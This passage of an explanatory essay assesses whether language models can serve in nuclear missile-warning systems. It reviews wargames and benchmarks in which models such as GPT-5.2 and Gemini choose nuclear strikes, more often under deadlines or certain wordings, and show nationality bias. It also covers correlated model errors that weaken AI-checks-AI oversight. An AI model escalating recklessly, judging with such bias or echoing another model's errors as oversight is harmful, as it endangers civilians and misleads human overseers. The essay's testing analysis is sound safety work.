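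Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, but the game's accident rule, which sometimes escalated moves at random, turned it into an all-out attack.

### What a deadline changed

Nine games had no deadline except a distant limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 played very differently in the two conditions:

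| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it crossed the threshold for nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Typical (median) highest action | Moving tactical nuclear weapons forward | Between threatening cities and a final warning |

The other two models' average escalation per turn hardly changed. Not every model, therefore, becomes aggressive under a deadline, and a test of one model is a poor guide to how another will behave.

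The deadline may not have caused the whole change in GPT-5.2 either. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the player's government faced destruction if it lost, and in another, the player read that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". A cleaner test would use the same story with and without a deadline.

Warning software should undergo that test before anyone gives it access to the countdown. Officers need to see how many minutes remain, but a language model that interprets sensor data doesn't need that information to judge whether a heat source is a missile. If its estimated probability of an attack rises as the deadline approaches without new data, the increase is an error.

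### Choosing a move and reading a sensor

In *Shall we play a game?*, a post about the study, Payne (2026) explained that he wanted to find out what the models thought about their enemy. The models received written briefings, with no infrared readings to interpret or radar to check. The rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the stronger action usually gained territory. How well or how recklessly a model played therefore doesn't show whether it could tell sunlight from a missile.

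In the scenario closest to a missile warning, intelligence agencies reported "with high confidence" that the opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike. One side's briefing also described its intelligence as moderate, with significant gaps. Playing that side, Claude cited the gaps, wrote that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent, and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini, apparently given the same briefing in another game, launched an all-out attack on turn four. By then, according to Gemini's reasoning, its opponent had issued three final warnings and was already using nuclear weapons, so the attack was no longer a response to an ambiguous warning.

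Claude's caution is encouraging, but it is one example, and the briefing included the reasons for doubt. An analyst looking at sensor data would have to find such reasons without being told.

The strategy game in *Age of LLM* (2026) comes closer in principle. Its early-warning signal alerts a player to a launch, but only if the player can currently see an enemy missile silo. The signal never went off, and in all 46 matches that ended in a nuclear attack, the losing model had no information that a weapon was on its way. The matches therefore don't show how a model would respond to such a signal, true or false.

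### Later models and other rules

Newer models have since replaced the three that Payne tested. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, collecting about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate a crisis. In those 76, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent.

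*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found far higher rates with nine models, again including GPT-5.2. Each model advised a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game. The opponent had no nuclear weapons, a launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions did not mention civilians or morality.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | Situation | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis, with no score | Under 2% of answers |
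| Payne | A long game without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne | A game with a deadline | Every game |
| Touchent | The last move, with no retaliation possible | 93 to 100% of runs |

The units differ, and Payne's figures may include some threats. Even so, the range is so wide that it makes little sense to ask how aggressive GPT-5.2 is without specifying the situation.

Small changes in wording can also matter. In Touchent's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of English runs when its side was already winning, and in none of the Japanese runs. When he added an instruction to reason only in English, the English figure rose to 93 percent. That instruction contains no information about the crisis, so a warning model that reacted to it the same way would be unusable. The percentages are rough because each condition had only 30 runs, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due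 to chance.

A model's answer can also change with the country named. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of escalation answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. They caution that some of this difference could be appropriate, since countries have different nuclear policies. The test for a warning analyst should be stricter. A model should describe the same heat signature the same way whichever country it comes from, and report any difference in the base rate separately.

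In an informal test of newer models, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery, killing 1,000 enemy civilians, to save 1,000 civilians on its own side. It agreed in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none of 32 when they were American. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The test is weak evidence about warning analysis because it comes from a blog post and concerns a choice of action, but the difference between the models is a reason to test the exact model a military plans to use.

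Researchers don't yet know what drives these differences. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used AI players in a wargame between two nuclear-armed countries and concluded that the source of AI escalation is unknown.

### When two models make the same mistake

A military could ask several models and act only when they agree, but this works only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) checked whether models do, using two public collections of multiple-choice answers. For every pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

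| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed on their mistakes more often, by about seven percentage points on HuggingFace and two on Helm. But accurate models tended to share mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The two best models from different suppliers may therefore be less independent than two less accurate ones.

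Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Simple agreement is misleading because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time will agree on at least 81 percent of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues therefore adjusted for accuracy. They also counted different wrong answers as disagreement and used the probabilities each model gave to all the possible answers.

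Neither result can be converted directly into a false-alarm rate. If the question is whether an alarm is an attack, there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure is then how often both are wrong about the same alarm.

Suppose two models are each right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on 4 percent of questions. Suppose instead that they are both wrong on 15 percent, and that on questions with four possible answers they pick the same wrong one 60 percent of the time, as on Helm. The table gives the chance that an answer is right when both models agree on it:

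| | Four possible answers | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated mistakes | 98% | 94% |
| Both wrong on 15% of questions | 89% | 83% |

On the yes-or-no question, when two overlapping models agree, their answer is barely more reliable than that of one model alone, which is right 80 percent of the time. An officer who treated the second model's answer as independent confirmation would be far too confident, much like one who ignored that two sensor alarms can have a common cause.

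The 15 percent figure is hypothetical, and exam questions are very different from missile warning. Still, the errors of missile-warning models could easily overlap more than those of general models, because developers would have to train them on much the same recorded launches and simulated attacks. Little other data exists. Developers can measure part of the overlap by giving two models the same harmless events and counting how often both classify an event as an attack.

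Using one model to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues had a model grade the others, it overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. In the student's experiment, GPT-3.5 had read another AI's verdict before agreeing with it, but models can also make the same mistake without seeing each other's answers, so keeping them separate doesn't prevent this.

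### Confidence without any attacks to check it against

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Warning software needs this property because an overconfident score could let an ambiguous alarm pass a hold rule.

The historical record allows a partial test, because none of the 147 possible threats that American officers conferred about in 1979 and early 1980 was an attack. Suppose a model had given each alarm the same chance of being real, and that the alarms were independent. The test is how likely 147 alarms without an attack would have been if the model's figure were correct.

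| Chance the model gives each alarm | Probability of no attack in 147 alarms |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 5 million |
| 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 23% |
| 0.1% | 86% |
| 0.0001% | More than 99.9% |

The record would be enough to show that a model was wrong if it gave an estimate of 10 percent every time. It would not show whether an estimate of 0.1 percent was more accurate than one of 0.0001 percent, which is 1,000 times smaller. It also contains no test of whether the model would give a high estimate during a real attack.

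Payne's games offer some evidence about forecasting, though not about calibration. Claude's forecasts of the opponent's next action were the closest on average, and GPT-5.2's were also reasonably close. But 11 percent of GPT-5.2's forecasts were far too low, as were 8 percent of Gemini's and 6 percent of Claude's. Those misses matter more than the average because an attack is the kind of event that departs from what came before.

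In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then ordered several nuclear strikes, when Gemini had forecast a conventional offensive. In another, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only a limited nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 then issued a final warning before all-out war. Gemini's doubt was right, but its forecast didn't reflect that doubt enough. Officers should therefore not assume that a forecast is sound because it comes with a discussion of uncertainty.

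Repeating a question gives a cruder indication of doubt. In the test by Jensen and colleagues, models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43 percent of the time. On 24 percent of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Software could run its assessment five times and mark the result "unstable" if the answers differed. Matching answers would be much less informative, since a model can make the same mistake every time. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

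### Declining to answer

An analyst should be able to say that the evidence is thin. Jensen and colleagues' main test did not include an option to ask for more information, and outright refusals were rare. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, often to combine options or attach conditions. Models may therefore seem decisive partly because of the choices they are given. A test for warning software should always include "wait for the second sensor" as an option, and score it as correct when the data justify waiting.

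A model may refuse to answer without recognising that the evidence is ambiguous. Touchent reports that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but that all nine answered when he presented the decision as a move in a game. Their responses changed because of the wording, not the strength of the evidence.

*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) contains a more useful test. A model reads a case and must choose between "act" and "hold", but some versions omit how bad a false alarm would be, how bad a miss would be, or both. The model must first identify what is missing. It then estimates the probability of the event, and decides between the two options only if the case includes both pieces of information.

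If a false alarm carries a penalty of 100 and a miss a penalty of 500, for example, acting is better at any probability of attack above one in six. Nobody has agreed on such penalties for a nuclear launch, so a warning model should output a probability and a statement that it cannot recommend a decision. This matches the earlier argument for a display without advice.

### An event with no examples

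A model that is well calibrated on ordinary events may not be well calibrated on a nuclear attack. Language models are trained on many novels, histories and works of strategic theory about nuclear war, but these don't record what sensors would detect. Payne based his fictional countries loosely on the Cold War superpowers so that the models could draw on what they had learned. He acknowledged that completely unfamiliar countries would instead test whether models can reason about situations absent from their training.

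That is the more important test for warning software. Engineers could remove one type of missile from the training data, train the model on the rest, and see whether it identifies the missing type as a missile, calls it harmless or reports that it can't classify it. The last answer would be best if the readings were unlike anything in the data. Even a good result would show only that the model can handle a new missile. A real attack could also involve jamming, damaged sensors and hundreds of launches at once.

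### Scenarios that are too convincing

Generative AI can also write the missing examples. From a few ambiguous reports, it can produce a detailed account of what an enemy is planning, with maps, images and a timetable. Some scholars of nuclear strategy worry that such accounts will make a threat seem better supported than it is, for example by giving a motive for an unexplained troop movement without any sensor evidence for it. Planners who see simulated paths to nuclear war every week may also come to regard them as normal. If each side prepares for what its own simulations predict, each may take the other's preparations as proof that its predictions were right.

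Probability theory supports part of this worry. Suppose a scenario has five steps, from a fake exercise to a surprise launch. If the first step has a 50 percent chance of happening, and each later step has a 50 percent chance of following the one before, the whole scenario has a probability of about 3 percent. Each extra step makes the scenario less likely but easier to picture. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) add that AI could amplify leaders' mental blind spots and overwhelm them with information during a crisis.

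The scholars who criticise generated scenarios also think the technology could detect threats earlier, help filter out false alarms and give leaders more time. They think it could also produce alternative scenarios that challenge what leaders already believe. Holmes and Wheeler, who are more optimistic, argue that unemotional analysis could help leaders understand an opponent and find room for restraint. According to recent reports, analysts used software during an India–Pakistan crisis to clarify activity at Pakistani bases, which reduced the risk of mistaking routine movements for nuclear preparations.

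The argument about vivid scenarios rests mainly on invented crises, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. People may also resist a polished account. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations. Such scrutiny is useful in a slow crisis, but leaders would have little time for it during a missile alarm.

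Software could balance an attack scenario with a harmless one of equal length and detail, but officers might choose whichever story is better told. During a missile alarm, a short table of possible causes and checks is safer. Generated scenarios are better suited to peacetime exercises, when officers have hours to ask which details came from a sensor.
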